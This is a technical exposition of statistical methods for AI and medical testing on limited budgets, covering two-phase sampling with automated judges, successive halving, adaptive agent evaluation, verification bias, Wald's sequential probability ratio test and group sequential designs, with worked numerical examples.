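Feng's laboratory escalates the highest-scoring compounds, which makes sense if it cannot use a compound without confirming it. A tester who can act on the screening score alone should use the confirming tests on lower-scoring cases instead. In *The Limits of AI-Driven Allocation*, Cortes-Gomez, Patiño and colleagues (2026) study programs that allocate a limited resource, such as cash transfers or landmine clearance. These programs have a predicted risk for everyone and can check the truth for only a few. The paper proves that a program should help those at highest risk without checking them, and check those just below.

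Suppose 100 people have risks of needing a medicine spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a clinic has 20 doses and can check whether 10 people need it. If the clinic treats the 20 people at highest risk without checking anyone, 18 of the doses go to people who need them, on average. If it checks the 10 people at highest risk, the number rises only to 18.4, because nearly all of them need the medicine. If it checks the people with risks between 0.78 and 0.88, the number rises to 19.3.

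The best range to check always includes the cutoff that the program would use if it couldn't check anyone. When a program must also split its budget between checking and helping, the best cutoff depends only on the ratio of the two costs. These results assume that the predicted risks are exactly right. If a model gives a high-risk person a low score, a rule that checks only borderline cases won't find the mistake.

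### Estimating a rate from cheap and costly measurements

A tester may need only an overall rate, such as the share of an AI model's responses that are harmful, rather than a verdict on each response. The usual design is then *two-phase sampling*, which Jerzy Neyman introduced in 1938. *Optimum Allocation for Adaptive Multi-Wave Sampling in R* (2021) describes a typical use in epidemiology, where researchers collect demographic information on a whole population and run an expensive laboratory test on only some of its members.

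Suppose an automated judge sorts *n*′ responses into groups, for instance "flagged" and "cleared", and people then review *n* of them. Let *W* be the share of responses in a group, and let σ be the standard deviation of the true labels within it. If people review *n*ₕ responses from group *h*, the variance of the estimated rate is

*V* = *S*²/*n*′ + Σ *W*ₕ²σₕ²/*n*ₕ

where *S*² is the variance between the group averages. The first term reflects uncertainty about how big each group is, and the second reflects the fact that people review only part of each group.

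Adding a review to group *h* lowers the variance by about *W*ₕ²σₕ²/*n*ₕ², so moving reviews between groups stops helping once this quantity is the same in every group. The number of reviews in each group should therefore be proportional to *W*ₕσₕ, a rule called *Neyman allocation*. Large groups and groups with mixed labels get more reviews. The second term then becomes *D*²/*n*, where *n* is the total number of reviews and *D* is the sum of all the *W*ₕσₕ.

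The tester also has to choose *n*′ and *n* within a budget of *c*₁*n*′ + *c*₂*n*. Minimizing the variance gives

*n*/*n*′ = (*D*/*S*) × √(*c*₁/*c*₂)

The best share of responses to send to human review is inversely proportional to the square root of the price of review, so if review becomes 100 times as expensive, the share falls only tenfold.

Suppose the judge flags 10% of responses, and half of the flagged responses and 1% of the cleared ones are harmful, for an overall rate of 5.9%. A judgment costs $0.10, a human review costs $10, and the budget is $10,000. The formulas give about 9,530 judgments and 905 reviews. The standard error is 0.49 percentage points, compared with 0.75 if the tester spends the whole budget on 1,000 human reviews. Matching that precision with human reviews alone would cost about $23,300.

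Nearly two thirds of those reviews go to responses that the judge cleared. Harm is rare among these responses, but they outnumber the flagged ones nine to one. A tester who reviewed only flagged responses and assumed the others were harmless would estimate a harm rate of 5%, no matter how many reviews they paid for. If the judge's flags carry no information, the two groups have the same average, *S* is zero, and any money spent on the judge is wasted.

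These formulas use the spread within each group, which the tester does not know in advance. *Optimal two-phase sampling designs for generalized raking estimators with multiple parameters* (2025) explains that the tester can estimate the spread from the first-stage data if those data track the second-stage measurement closely. Otherwise, the tester can review in several waves and use each wave to plan the next, a method the paper credits to McIsaac and Cook (2015). *Optimal multi-wave sampling for regression modelling in two-phase designs* (2020) extends Neyman allocation to regression by using each person's influence on the estimated coefficient in place of their label.

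### Pairing an automated judge with people

Recent work on evaluating language models uses the same idea without fixed groups. In *prediction-powered inference*, an evaluator averages the judge's scores over all items, then corrects that average using the differences between human and judge scores on a reviewed subset. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) derives rules for which items the more expensive rater should score. It finds that the benefit depends on how large the judge's errors are overall, how much the expensive rater's scores vary, and how unevenly the judge's errors are spread. When the errors are uneven, the evaluator can concentrate expensive ratings where the judge is unreliable, just as Neyman allocation takes more samples from groups with a larger spread. The expensive rater can be a larger model instead of a person.

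*Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (Ham, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents SCALE, a method that tests whether the rate of some property in a population is low or high instead of estimating the rate. For each item, the evaluator can ask only a person, only the judge, or the judge first and then a person. The evaluator keeps a running likelihood ratio and stops when it passes a boundary, as in Wald's sequential test.

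In their simulations, the rate is either 10% or 20%, and the judge labels 80% of positive items and 80% of negative items correctly. Their formulas imply that a human label carries, on average, four to five times as much evidence as a verdict from the judge. A human label also carries five to seven times as much evidence after the judge calls an item positive as it does after a negative call. A positive call leaves the truth in doubt, since the item has a 31% chance of being positive if the rate is 10% and a 50% chance if it is 20%. After a negative call, the chance is only 3% or 6%, so a person will usually agree with the judge.

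Ham and colleagues set the cost of acquiring an item and the cost of querying the judge at one unit each, and allowed 1% error rates in both directions. When a human label cost 10 units, SCALE cost an average of 1,093 units in the worse of the two cases, 36% less than the 1,718 for people alone. The judge alone cost 2,021. The saving was about 20% when a human label cost 5 or 20 units. It disappeared at 2 units because asking people was almost always better, and at 50 because the judge alone was just as good. With error rates of 0.01%, the saving reached 39%.

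These savings assume that the evaluator already knows how often the judge makes mistakes. If not, Ham and colleagues recommend a pilot in which both the judge and a person label every item, and then stricter stopping boundaries to allow for the uncertainty. If 10% of items are positive and the evaluator wants to see 50 positives, the pilot needs about 500 human labels. The test that saved 36% had a pool of only 410 items. A pilot of that size would therefore use more human labels than it saves on a single test, and makes sense only if the evaluator can reuse its results.

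### When two stages do worse than one

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, studies tests in which people compare the answers of two AI models. The number of judgments needed depends on the *preference margin*, the distance between a model's win rate and 50%. A test with a 5% false alarm rate that detects a real difference 90% of the time needs about 2.63 / margin² judgments. If one model wins 56% of the time, the margin is 0.06 and the test needs about 731 judgments.

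An evaluator might try to save judgments by screening first, which means collecting a few judgments on every type of prompt and then using the rest of the budget on the types with the largest apparent margins. Lee proves that when the margins are similar across prompt types, no way of allocating judgments does substantially better than spreading them in proportion to how common each type is. Screening first does worse in his simulations because it uses judgments that the final test does not count, and the prompts it keeps are no more informative than the others. Screening first does better if a few types contain most of the difference.

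The screening overhead can be large. Lee recommends at least 10 × ln(*m*) screening judgments for each of *m* prompt types. With 20 types, that is 30 per type and 600 in total, more than many comparisons collect overall.

Lee also replayed both methods on existing human judgments. On Chatbot Arena, a public site where users submit their own prompts, screening first did not help on average and sometimes hurt. On MT-Bench, a small set of curated prompts, screening raised the average chance of detecting a difference from 6.7% to 8.1% across 15 pairs of models, but most pairs showed no improvement. Even 8.1% is too low to be useful. A positive result after screening also applies only to the prompts the evaluator kept, so it does not show which model people prefer overall.

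In Lagziel and Lehrer's model, whether a second stage helps depends on the share of cases the tester finally accepts. If a government can treat 3% of a population and gives the top 6% a more accurate second test, the people it treats have lower risks across the whole distribution than if it had used the first test alone. For two equally noisy tests with the same cutoff, Lagziel and Lehrer prove that one stage is better than two whenever the accepted share is small enough, whatever the distribution of risks and noise. In their example, two stages are better once the government can treat more than 70% of people. By the same logic, a selective journal that requires two referees to approve each paper can do worse than one that uses a single referee.

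### Successive halving

A tester can also divide the budget among many stages. *Successive halving* starts with a set of candidates, gives each the same small number of trials, drops the worse half, and repeats until one remains. *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* (2015) credits the method to Karnin and colleagues (2013). Each round gets an equal share of the budget, so the number of trials per candidate doubles each time the number of candidates halves.

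Suppose an evaluator has 640 attempts to find the most effective of 16 ways of attacking a model, and splits them into four rounds of 160. Each method gets 10 attempts in the first round, and the survivors get 20 more in the second, 40 in the third and 80 in the fourth. The two finalists get a total of 150 attempts each, compared with 40 if the evaluator had divided the attempts evenly.

Successive halving is weakest in the first round, when it can eliminate the best method. If the best of 16 methods succeeds 40% of the time and the others succeed 20% of the time, the best one has about a 10% chance of finishing in the bottom half after 10 attempts per method. Starting with fewer methods would make this less likely, but the evaluator might then leave out the best one. *On Hyperparameter Optimization of Machine Learning Algorithms* (2020) identifies this trade-off as the main difficulty with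 successive halving. *Hyperband* (2016) addresses it by running successive halving several times with different numbers of starting candidates. By default, it keeps the best third in each round instead of the best half.

### Spending trials on the most harmful failures

Successive halving is designed to find a single best candidate, but an evaluator testing an AI agent usually wants to find many different failures, especially serious ones. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026), in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, tested this on 70 customer-service scenarios for an airline, using 824 recorded trials of an agent built on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. They gave each scenario an impact score, from 1 for looking up information to 5 for an irreversible action, and weighted each failure by that score.

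The method is a form of *Thompson sampling*. For each scenario, the evaluator keeps a probability distribution over its failure rate, draws one random value from that distribution, and multiplies the value by the scenario's impact score. The evaluator then runs the scenario with the highest result. Scenarios that the evaluator knows little about have wide distributions, so they sometimes produce high draws and get a trial. The evaluator also fits a model that predicts failures from features such as whether a task involves a payment, to get starting estimates for scenarios that have not yet run.

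With 50 trials, 6% of the total, the adaptive method found 86% of the points that an oracle knowing every result in advance could have found. Running the scenarios in rotation found 25%. Rotation used 34% of its trials on scenarios that did not fail in any recorded trial, compared with 3% for the adaptive method.

Much of this gain is possible without Thompson sampling. A simpler rule found 82% by usually running the scenario with the highest product of impact score and observed failure rate. The advantage of adaptive testing also shrinks as the budget grows. With 700 trials, rotation found 81% and the adaptive methods found almost everything. The experiment covered one airline benchmark and replayed recorded trials, so other tasks could give different results.

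With 50 trials and 70 scenarios, at least 20 scenarios never run. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury warn that a scenario that gets few trials because it has shown no failures "should not be interpreted as verified safe". They add that if an impact score wrongly rates a dangerous scenario as harmless, it would steer trials away from that scenario. The failure rate among the chosen trials also doesn't estimate the agent's overall failure rate, because the evaluator chose scenarios likely to fail.

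### Testing some of the cases that the screen cleared

A tester who concentrates the budget on suspicious cases learns little about the rest. If the tester verifies only the cases that the screen flagged, every dangerous case they find is one that the screen caught, so the screen will appear to have a sensitivity of 100%, whatever its real miss rate. This is called *verification bias*. According to Ham and colleagues, Begg and Greenes showed in 1983 that an analysis must account for how the screen influenced which cases the tester verified.

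Testers can correct this by giving the confirming test to a random sample of cleared cases. Suppose a screen with 80% sensitivity and a 10% false alarm rate tests 10,000 cases, of which 500 are dangerous. It flags 400 dangerous cases and 950 safe ones, and clears 100 dangerous cases and 8,550 safe ones. If the tester confirms all the flagged cases and a random 10% of the cleared ones, they will find about 10 dangerous cases among the 865 cleared cases they test. Because they tested one in ten cleared cases, they multiply by ten to estimate 100 misses, which gives an estimated sensitivity of 400/500, or 80%. Without that multiplication, the estimate would be 400/410, or 98%.

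The tester has to sample cases at random, or at least know each case's chance of selection. If the tester picks cleared cases because they look suspicious, nobody can tell how many other cleared cases each one represents. *A maximin optimal approach for sampling designs in two-phase studies* (2023) credits McNamee (2002) with the best sampling rule for estimating a test's sensitivity and specificity. It also notes that the best rule for estimating one quantity may be poor for another, so a plan that finds the most dangerous cases is usually not the best for measuring the miss rate.

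Following up on cleared cases takes many tests when misses are rare. In the example, it adds 865 confirming tests to the 1,350 that the flagged cases need. If the tester finds exactly 10 dangerous cases among those 865, the 95% confidence interval for the screen's sensitivity still runs from about 69% to 89%. Testing only 2% of cleared cases would take 173 tests, but there would be a 13% chance of finding none of the 100 dangerous cases the screen missed.

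## Wald's sequential probability ratio test

Wald's *sequential probability ratio test* is the standard rule for stopping a single test early. The tester updates the likelihood ratio after every observation and stops when it becomes very large or very small.

### The algorithm

In the 20/40 example, a success is twice as probable at a 40% success rate as at a 20% rate, so each success multiplies the likelihood ratio by 2. A failure has a probability of 60% at the higher rate and 80% at the lower one, so each failure multiplies the ratio by 0.75. It is easier to add logarithms than to multiply, so the usual version of the test, which Lauritzen (2004), in *More on the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, sets out for success-or-failure data, keeps a running total of the log likelihood ratio. With 5% error rates in both directions, it works as follows:

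1. Start the total at zero.
2. After each attempt, add 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) if the model succeeded, or subtract 0.288 if it failed.
3. If the total is 2.944 or more, stop and flag the model. If it is −2.944 or less, stop and clear the model.
4. Otherwise, run another attempt.

Here is a short run.

| Attempt | Result | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Success | 0.693 |
| 2 | Failure | 0.405 |
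| 3 | Success | 1.099 |
| 4 | Success | 1.792 |
| 5 | Failure | 1.504 |
| 6 | Success | 2.197 |
| 7 | Failure | 1.910 |
| 8 | Success | 2.603 |
| 9 | Success | 3.296 |

The ninth attempt takes the total past 2.944, so the evaluator stops and flags the model. Six successes in nine attempts are 27 times as probable if the success rate is 40% as they are if it is 20%.

The evaluator can also apply the rule by counting successes. After *n* attempts, the rule flags the model if it has succeeded at least 3.0 + 0.293*n* times and clears it if it has succeeded at most 0.293*n* − 3.0 times. On a graph of successes against attempts, these thresholds are parallel lines. The rule can flag the model after as few as five attempts, if all succeed, and clear it after as few as eleven, if all fail.

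### Where the boundaries come from

Let *B* be the likelihood ratio at which the evaluator flags, let α be the false alarm rate, and let β be the miss rate. Every sequence of results that ends in a flag is at least *B* times as probable for an alarming model as for an acceptable one. Adding up all such sequences, the total probability of a flag is also at least *B* times as high for an alarming model. That probability is 1 − β for an alarming model and α for an acceptable one, so

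1 − β ≥ *B*α, or *B* ≤ (1 − β)/α

The same argument for the lower boundary *A* gives *A* ≥ β/(1 − α). Wald's approximation treats both inequalities as equalities. With 5% error rates, *B* is 0.95/0.05 = 19 and *A* is 1/19, so the boundaries on the natural log scale are ±2.944. If the evaluator allows only 1% misses and keeps the false alarm rate at 5%, the lower log boundary drops to −4.55 and the upper one rises only slightly, to 2.99.

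### Overshoot

The inequalities become equalities only if the likelihood ratio lands exactly on a boundary when the test stops. Usually it jumps past the boundary, which is called *overshoot*. In the run above, the evaluator stopped at a ratio of 27, past the boundary of 19.

The lecture notes *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003) give a case without overshoot, in which a success doubles the likelihood ratio and a failure halves it, as happens when the two hypotheses are success rates of 1/3 and 2/3. With boundaries of 16 and 1/16, the ratio can't skip over a boundary, so both error rates are exactly 1/17, or 5.9%.

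Overshoot makes the final evidence stronger than the boundary requires, so errors are usually rarer than planned. In the 20/40 example, adding up the probabilities of all possible runs gives a false alarm rate of 3.9% and a miss rate of 4.4%. The false alarm rate is further below 5% because a success moves the total by 0.693 and can carry it well past the upper boundary, while a failure moves it by only 0.288.

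Fischer and Ramdas (2024) explain in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* that the approximate boundaries keep the sum of the two error rates at or below α + β, but one of the two can exceed its own limit. With 5% targets, either rate could be as high as 5.26% if the other is close to zero. An evaluator who needs both limits to hold can use the boundaries 1/α and β, here 20 and 1/20. This changes little in the 20/40 example. On the 17th attempt, for instance, a flag requires nine successes instead of eight.

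Strict boundaries leave some of the allowed error unused. Fischer and Ramdas use part of it by multiplying each new likelihood ratio by a factor of at least 1. They make the factor as large as possible while ensuring that the running product, cut off at 1/α, does not grow on average when the null hypothesis is true. In simulations with normally distributed data, this saved 3.4% to 11.8% of observations in a test that stops only to reject the null hypothesis. The saving was greatest when the hypotheses were far apart, because each observation then moves the ratio more and the ratio overshoots the boundary by more. For a small success-or-failure test, an evaluator can instead compute the exact error rates for several pairs of boundaries and choose a pair that meets the error limits.

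### How many attempts the test takes

The number of attempts varies from run to run, so statisticians describe a sequential test by its *average sample number*, the expected number of observations at a given true value. It follows from a result called Wald's identity:

average total when the test stops = average number of attempts × average change per attempt

This holds even though the results determine when the test stops, because whether attempt 10 takes place depends only on the first nine results, which give no information about the tenth.

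For a model with a 40% success rate, the running total changes by an average of 0.4 × 0.693 − 0.6 × 0.288 = 0.105 per attempt. If there were no overshoot, the total would end at 2.944 in 95% of runs and at −2.944 in the other 5%, for an average of 2.65. Dividing 2.65 by 0.105 gives an average of about 25 attempts. For a model with a 20% success rate, the average change is −0.092, and the same calculation gives about 29 attempts.

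At a true rate of 29.3%, the average change is zero, so the identity can't be used this way. A companion identity applies instead, in which the average squared total equals the average number of attempts times the average squared change. This gives an average of 2.944² / 0.199, or about 43 attempts.

These figures are too low because of overshoot, the small distance the total travels past the boundary. The next table compares them with more exact calculations.

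| True success rate | Average attempts, ignoring overshoot | Average attempts, with overshoot |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 29 | 31 |
| 29.3% | 43 | 50 |
| 40% | 25 | 28 |

The sequential test keeps both exact error rates below 5%, so the fair comparison is with the fixed test of 60 attempts. On average, it saves about half of those attempts when the true rate is 20% or 40%. At a 40% rate, half of the runs end by the 23rd attempt, but about 8% last longer than 60.

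The sequential test also saves about half the attempts when the hypotheses are closer together. A fixed test takes about 200 attempts to tell a 20% rate from a 30% rate, while the sequential test averages about 94 if the true rate is 30% and 103 if it is 20%, ignoring overshoot.

### The optimality theorem

Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that a sequential probability ratio test needs the fewest observations on average among all tests of the same two hypotheses whose error rates are no higher than its own. The error rates are the probabilities of rejecting each hypothesis when it is true. The result holds whichever of the two hypotheses is true, provided each one completely specifies the distribution of the data.

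Surprisingly, the same test is best under both hypotheses. *The sequential probability ratio test* notes that one might have expected a trade-off, in which a test that took longer under the first hypothesis could finish sooner under the second.

The theorem applies at the test's actual error rates. In the 20/40 example, these are 3.9% and 4.4%, and no test with error rates that low or lower can use fewer attempts on average, whether the true rate is 20% or 40%. A test that used the full 5% allowance on each side might use fewer.

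The companion notes *Proof of optimality of the SPRT* (2003) explain that the proof introduces prior probabilities and costs, which do not appear in the theorem itself. In outline, the proof starts with an evaluator who assigns a prior probability to each hypothesis, a loss to each kind of error and a fixed cost to each attempt, and who wants to minimize the expected total of losses and costs.

The evaluator's best choice at any point depends only on the current probability that the model is dangerous, because money already spent can't be recovered and future attempts behave the same way however many came before. When this probability is close to 0 or 1, another attempt costs more than it is worth. Continuing is worthwhile only within a single range in between. With a fixed prior, a range of probabilities corresponds to a range of likelihood ratios, so the cheapest rule is a sequential probability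 ratio test.

Conversely, for any such test and any prior, some choice of losses and cost per attempt makes that test the rule with the lowest expected total cost. Another test with error rates no higher therefore can't have a lower average number of attempts when the average over the two hypotheses is weighted by the prior. Since this holds for every prior, including priors that put nearly all the weight on one hypothesis, it holds for each hypothesis separately.

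### True rates between the two hypotheses

The theorem covers only true rates of exactly 20% or 40%. A real model may succeed 30% of the time, and then the total drifts very slowly and the test takes longest. At that rate, about 28% of runs last more than 60 attempts.

This gets worse as the error limits get stricter. With no drift, the total wanders at random, so the average number of attempts needed to reach a boundary grows with the square of its distance. With 0.1% error rates, the boundaries are at ±6.9 and the test averages about 66 attempts at a 40% rate and 75 at a 20% rate, ignoring overshoot. At 29.3%, where there is no drift, it averages about 239, whereas a fixed test with the same error rates takes about 190. Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, warn that the expected number of attempts can be much larger than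 in the fixed test when the true rate lies between the two hypotheses.

The *Kiefer-Weiss problem* is to find the test with the smallest worst-case average sample size. According to Bartroff and Tartakovsky, nobody has found an exact solution in general. An easier version is to minimize the average sample size at one chosen value between the hypotheses, and Lorden's 2-SPRT of 1976 comes very close to solving it.

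Lorden's method runs two one-sided tests at the same time. In the 20/40 example, the evaluator picks an intermediate rate, such as 29.3%, and compares it with 20% in one test and 40% in the other. With a threshold of ten, for example, the evaluator flags the model as soon as the data are ten times as probable at 29.3% as at 20%, and clears it as soon as they are ten times as probable at 29.3% as at 40%. The two error rates then add up to at most 10%, the same limit as with Wald's boundaries.

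The two boundary lines now slope toward each other and meet, so the region in which testing continues is a triangle. In this example the test always ends by the 93rd attempt. But the earliest possible flag now comes after seven straight successes instead of five, and the earliest possible clearance after fifteen straight failures instead of eleven. In Lorden's calculations for normally distributed data, the 2-SPRT was, at the intermediate value, more than 99% as efficient as the best possible test.

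### A cap on the number of attempts

The sequential probability ratio test ends with probability 1, but it has no limit on the number of attempts, which is a problem for an evaluator with a deadline. A *truncated* test caps the number of attempts. If the test reaches the cap without crossing either boundary, the evaluator chooses the hypothesis the data favor.

Truncation adds errors because some runs end before the evidence is strong. Suppose the evaluator in the 20/40 example caps the test at 60 attempts and, if the test is still undecided then, flags the model if it has succeeded at least 18 times. The false alarm rate rises from 3.9% to 5.6% and the miss rate from 4.4% to 5.9%. The average number of attempts falls only slightly, to about 27 at a 40% success rate and 29 at a 20% rate. A cap of 90 keeps both error rates below 5%. The evaluator could also keep the cap of 60 and move the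 boundaries outward until the error rates are acceptable.

Fischer and Ramdas note that when the cap is small and the data are simple, a tester can calculate the exact error rates for any pair of boundaries. Clinical trials commonly use this approach with a few planned looks at the data instead of one after every patient.

### Attempts that are not independent

The optimality theorem also assumes that observations are independent and come from the same distribution, but deriving the boundaries requires only the correct likelihood ratio for the whole sequence of results. The error limits therefore still hold for dependent data if the evaluator can calculate that ratio. According to Bartroff and Tartakovsky, Lai showed in 1981 that the test is still close to optimal for many kinds of dependent data when the error rates are very small.

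In practice, evaluators are more likely to use the formula for independent attempts when the attempts are not independent. Suppose an evaluator runs each task five times and the model gets the same result on all five. If an acceptable model can solve 20% of tasks, it has a 20% chance of solving the first one five times, which is enough for a flag. The false alarm rate is then at least 20% instead of 5%. Real repetitions are rarely this similar, but any positive correlation within tasks raises the error rates.

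### Hypotheses that cover a range of rates

Evaluators usually want to know whether a model's success rate is at most 20% or at least 40%, not whether it is exactly 20% or 40%, and the same test answers this question. Successes become rarer as the true rate falls, so among rates of 20% or less, false alarms are most common at 20%. Likewise, among rates of 40% or more, misses are most common at 40%. The test's error guarantees don't cover the rates in between, which statisticians call the *indifference zone*. At 29%, the test flags the model about half the time.

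An evaluator who can't name a specific alarming rate but wants to detect anything above 20% can use a *mixture*, which averages the likelihood over many alternative rates and divides the result by the likelihood at 20%. If every rate from 20% to 100% gets equal weight, the six successes in nine attempts from the earlier run give a ratio of 45, compared with 27 when the alternative is fixed at 40%. The error limit still holds because the evaluator chooses the weights before seeing any data, so flagging at a ratio of 20 or more raises false alarms at most 5% of the time.

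Another solution, the *generalized likelihood ratio*, uses whichever rate fits the data best. In the same run that rate is 6/9, and the ratio is 99. This ratio overstates the evidence because the evaluator chose the alternative after seeing the results. Two successes at the start give a ratio of 25, and a model with a true rate of exactly 20% produces them 4% of the time. With a fixed boundary of 20 and no cap, the test would eventually flag such a model, although this could take an extremely long time.

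The generalized ratio therefore needs different boundaries. The version that Bartroff and Tartakovsky describe has an indifference zone, and the tester stops when the best-fitting rate makes the data sufficiently more probable than one of the two hypotheses does. No test minimizes the average number of attempts at every true rate, but this one comes close to the minimum at all of them when avoiding errors matters much more than saving attempts.

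A third option is to estimate the alternative rate during the test, using only earlier attempts to choose the rate for the next one. Fischer and Ramdas explain that this also preserves the limit on false alarms. It requires some more observations than if the right alternative were known in advance.

### A stopping rule for sampled answers

Language model developers often improve accuracy by sampling many answers to a question and choosing among them. Easy questions need fewer samples than hard ones, so a stopping rule could save a lot of computing. Singh and Chowdhury (2026) use Wald's test for this in *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment*, then explain why its guarantee does not hold here.

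Their method groups responses by final answer and scores each group by its size and by a separate model's ratings of its members. The test checks whether the model would give the highest-scoring answer, called the leader, more than half the time. After four initial responses, the method sets two hypothetical rates for the leader, one below 50% and one above. It then raises a log-likelihood ratio each time a new response agrees with the leader and lowers it each time one disagrees. If the log-likelihood ratio reaches the upper boundary, the method accepts the leader. If it reaches the lower boundary, the method resets it to zero and continues. If another answer takes the lead, the method resets the log-likelihood ratio and sets new rates.

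Singh and Chowdhury say Wald's error limits do not apply because the method estimates the rates from the data, the leader can change, and the total is compared with the boundaries after every response. The third reason is not a problem, since Wald's test is designed for a check after every observation. The other two do matter, and they cause errors in two ways.

First, the estimated rates may not match the question. If the first four responses all give different answers, the method sets the lower rate at 25% and the upper one just above 50%. The test will then usually accept an answer with a true share of 45%, which is not a majority, because 45% is much closer to 50% than to 25%. Wald's test does not limit the error rate for true values between its two hypotheses.

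Second, each reset starts a new test. In the experiments, the nominal chance of wrongly accepting a leader was 10%. If the method ran five independent tests of weak leaders at that rate, the chance of at least one wrong acceptance would be 41%. Wald's limits apply to a single test that ends at either boundary, but here only the upper boundary ends the test.

The method still works well in practice. On 500 math problems, with the small model Qwen2.5-3B and at most 24 responses per problem, it was 74.6% accurate and used 13.2 responses on average. Generating all 24 responses and applying the same scoring gave 74.2%. An earlier method called ConSol, which applies Wald's test to the two most common answers, did better in this comparison, with 75.4% accuracy and 8 responses. These figures measure how often the final answer is correct, not how often the test accepted an answer that lacked a majority,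 which is the error Wald's boundaries are supposed to limit.

To limit that error, Singh and Chowdhury replace Wald's test with *e-processes*, running measures of evidence that stay valid no matter when the tester stops. Each answer gets its own e-process and a share of the total error allowance, so it no longer matters if the leading answer changes. With at most 512 responses per problem, this version was 78.0% accurate and used 196 responses on average, while the version based on Wald's test was 76.4% accurate and used 18. The e-process version stopped early on 65% of problems, compared with all of them for the Wald version, including those where no answer clearly had a majority.

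## Group sequential tests: a few planned looks at the data

Wald's test assumes that the evaluator checks the total after every attempt. This is awkward for a laboratory that runs attempts in parallel batches, or a clinical trial whose monitors meet twice a year. Xing and Fellouris (2022), in *3-stage and 4-stage tests with deterministic stage sizes and non-iid data*, note that continuous monitoring is often inconvenient or even infeasible in clinical trials and factory inspection. A *group sequential test* allows only a few looks at the data and sets a boundary for each one to keep the overall error rate within its limit.

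### Why repeated looks raise the false alarm rate

Suppose an evaluator compares two AI models on a benchmark. The usual test divides the observed difference by its standard error to get a number called *Z*. If the models are equally good, *Z* lies beyond ±1.96 only 5% of the time. An evaluator who checks *Z* several times, and stops the first time it lies beyond ±1.96, has a more than 5% chance of wrongly concluding that the models differ. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated this increase in 1969 for equally spaced looks.

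| Number of looks | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 3 | 11% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |

If the five looks used separate data, the chance of a false alarm would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. It is only 14% because each look includes all the data from the earlier ones. With equal batches, the second result is *Z*₂ = (*Z*₁ + *Y*)/√2, where *Y* is the result from the new batch alone. In general, the correlation between the results after *n*₁ and *n*₂ observations is √(*n*₁/*n*₂). This is 0.71 for the first and second looks and 0.89 for the fourth and fifth, so later looks add fewer new false alarms.

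Extra looks still add some false positives, because a result just short of the cutoff can cross it at a later look. If *Z*₁ is 1.90, the evaluator continues, and a *Y* above 0.87 in the new batch pushes the combined result past 1.96. That happens 19% of the time when the models are equally good.

*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) calls this "peeking" and warns that it invalidates the usual interpretation of p-values and confidence intervals. The paper proposes group sequential tests for comparing language and vision models, with a look after every batch of examples.

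### Pocock and O'Brien-Fleming boundaries

The simplest correction, proposed by Pocock in 1977, is to use the same stricter boundary at every look. For five looks and a 5% false alarm rate, the boundary is 2.413, which a single look would cross by chance 1.6% of the time. Five independent looks would need a higher boundary, about 2.57, but the looks are correlated.

O'Brien and Fleming proposed a boundary in 1979 that starts very high and falls.

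| Look | Pocock | O'Brien-Fleming |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.413 | 4.56 |
| 2 | 2.413 | 3.23 |
| 3 | 2.413 | 2.63 |
| 4 | 2.413 | 2.28 |
| 5 | 2.413 | 2.04 |

The thresholds for *Z* fall because the O'Brien-Fleming rule uses a constant boundary on a different scale. It multiplies *Z* by the square root of the look number to get a running total of the evidence, and it stops the test if that total passes 4.56 at any look. Early in the test, only a very large difference can push the total that high.

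Both methods require a larger maximum sample than a single test with the same power, because the early looks use some of the allowed error. Suppose a single test needs 1,000 observations to detect a certain difference 90% of the time. The table shows approximately how five looks change the required sample size.

| Design | Maximum | Average if the difference is real | Average if there is no difference |
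|---|---|---|---|
| Single test | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Pocock | 1,207 | 690 | 1,180 |
| O'Brien-Fleming | 1,026 | 750 | 1,020 |

Pocock's rule needs less data on average than the O'Brien-Fleming rule when there is a real difference, but more when there isn't one. It can also lead to an embarrassing result. If the final *Z* is 2.2, an evaluator using Pocock's boundary can't declare a difference, even though one who had looked only once would. The O'Brien-Fleming rule mostly avoids this because its last boundary is close to 1.96.

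Arviv and colleagues use Pocock's approach in their experiments and say they chose it for demonstration, as a balanced option for testing in batches. Their version assumes the observations are independent, *Z* roughly follows a normal curve, and the evaluator fixes the number of looks in advance.

### Three looks in the 20/40 example

The evaluator in the 20/40 example wants to flag only a high success rate, so the test is one-sided. For three equally spaced looks and a 5% false alarm rate, the last O'Brien-Fleming boundary is 1.71. The fixed test needs about 54 attempts, so the looks come after 18, 36 and 54.

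The standard deviation of the number of successes in *n* attempts is 0.4√*n* at a 20% rate. At that look the boundary is 1.71 × √(54/*n*), and when the two are multiplied, *n* cancels out. The evaluator therefore flags the model if the number of successes is at least

0.2*n* + 1.71 × 0.4 × √54 = 0.2*n* + 5.03

This means flagging the model at 9 successes out of 18, 13 out of 36 or 16 out of 54. Each is about five more successes than a safe model would average.

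A model with a 40% success rate reaches the first cutoff 26% of the time and one of the first two 74% of the time, so the test uses 36 attempts on average. For a model with a 20% success rate, the average is 53.6, because the test stops early only when it flags the model, and it rarely flags a safe one.

The exact false alarm rate of this design is 6.4%, above the 5% target. The fixed test of 54 attempts already had a rate of 6.0%, and the two early looks add the other 0.4 percentage points. If the test is planned for 60 attempts, with looks after 20, 40 and 60, the same formula gives cutoffs of 10, 14 and 18 successes, and the exact false alarm rate falls to 4.9%.

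### Stopping early to clear a model

Most models that an evaluator tests may be safe, and a design that can stop early only to flag a dangerous model saves almost no testing on the safe ones. Simon's trials avoid this problem by stopping early when few patients respond. Statisticians call this kind of cutoff a *futility boundary*. In a test for a dangerous ability, an evaluator who reaches it stops testing and clears the model.

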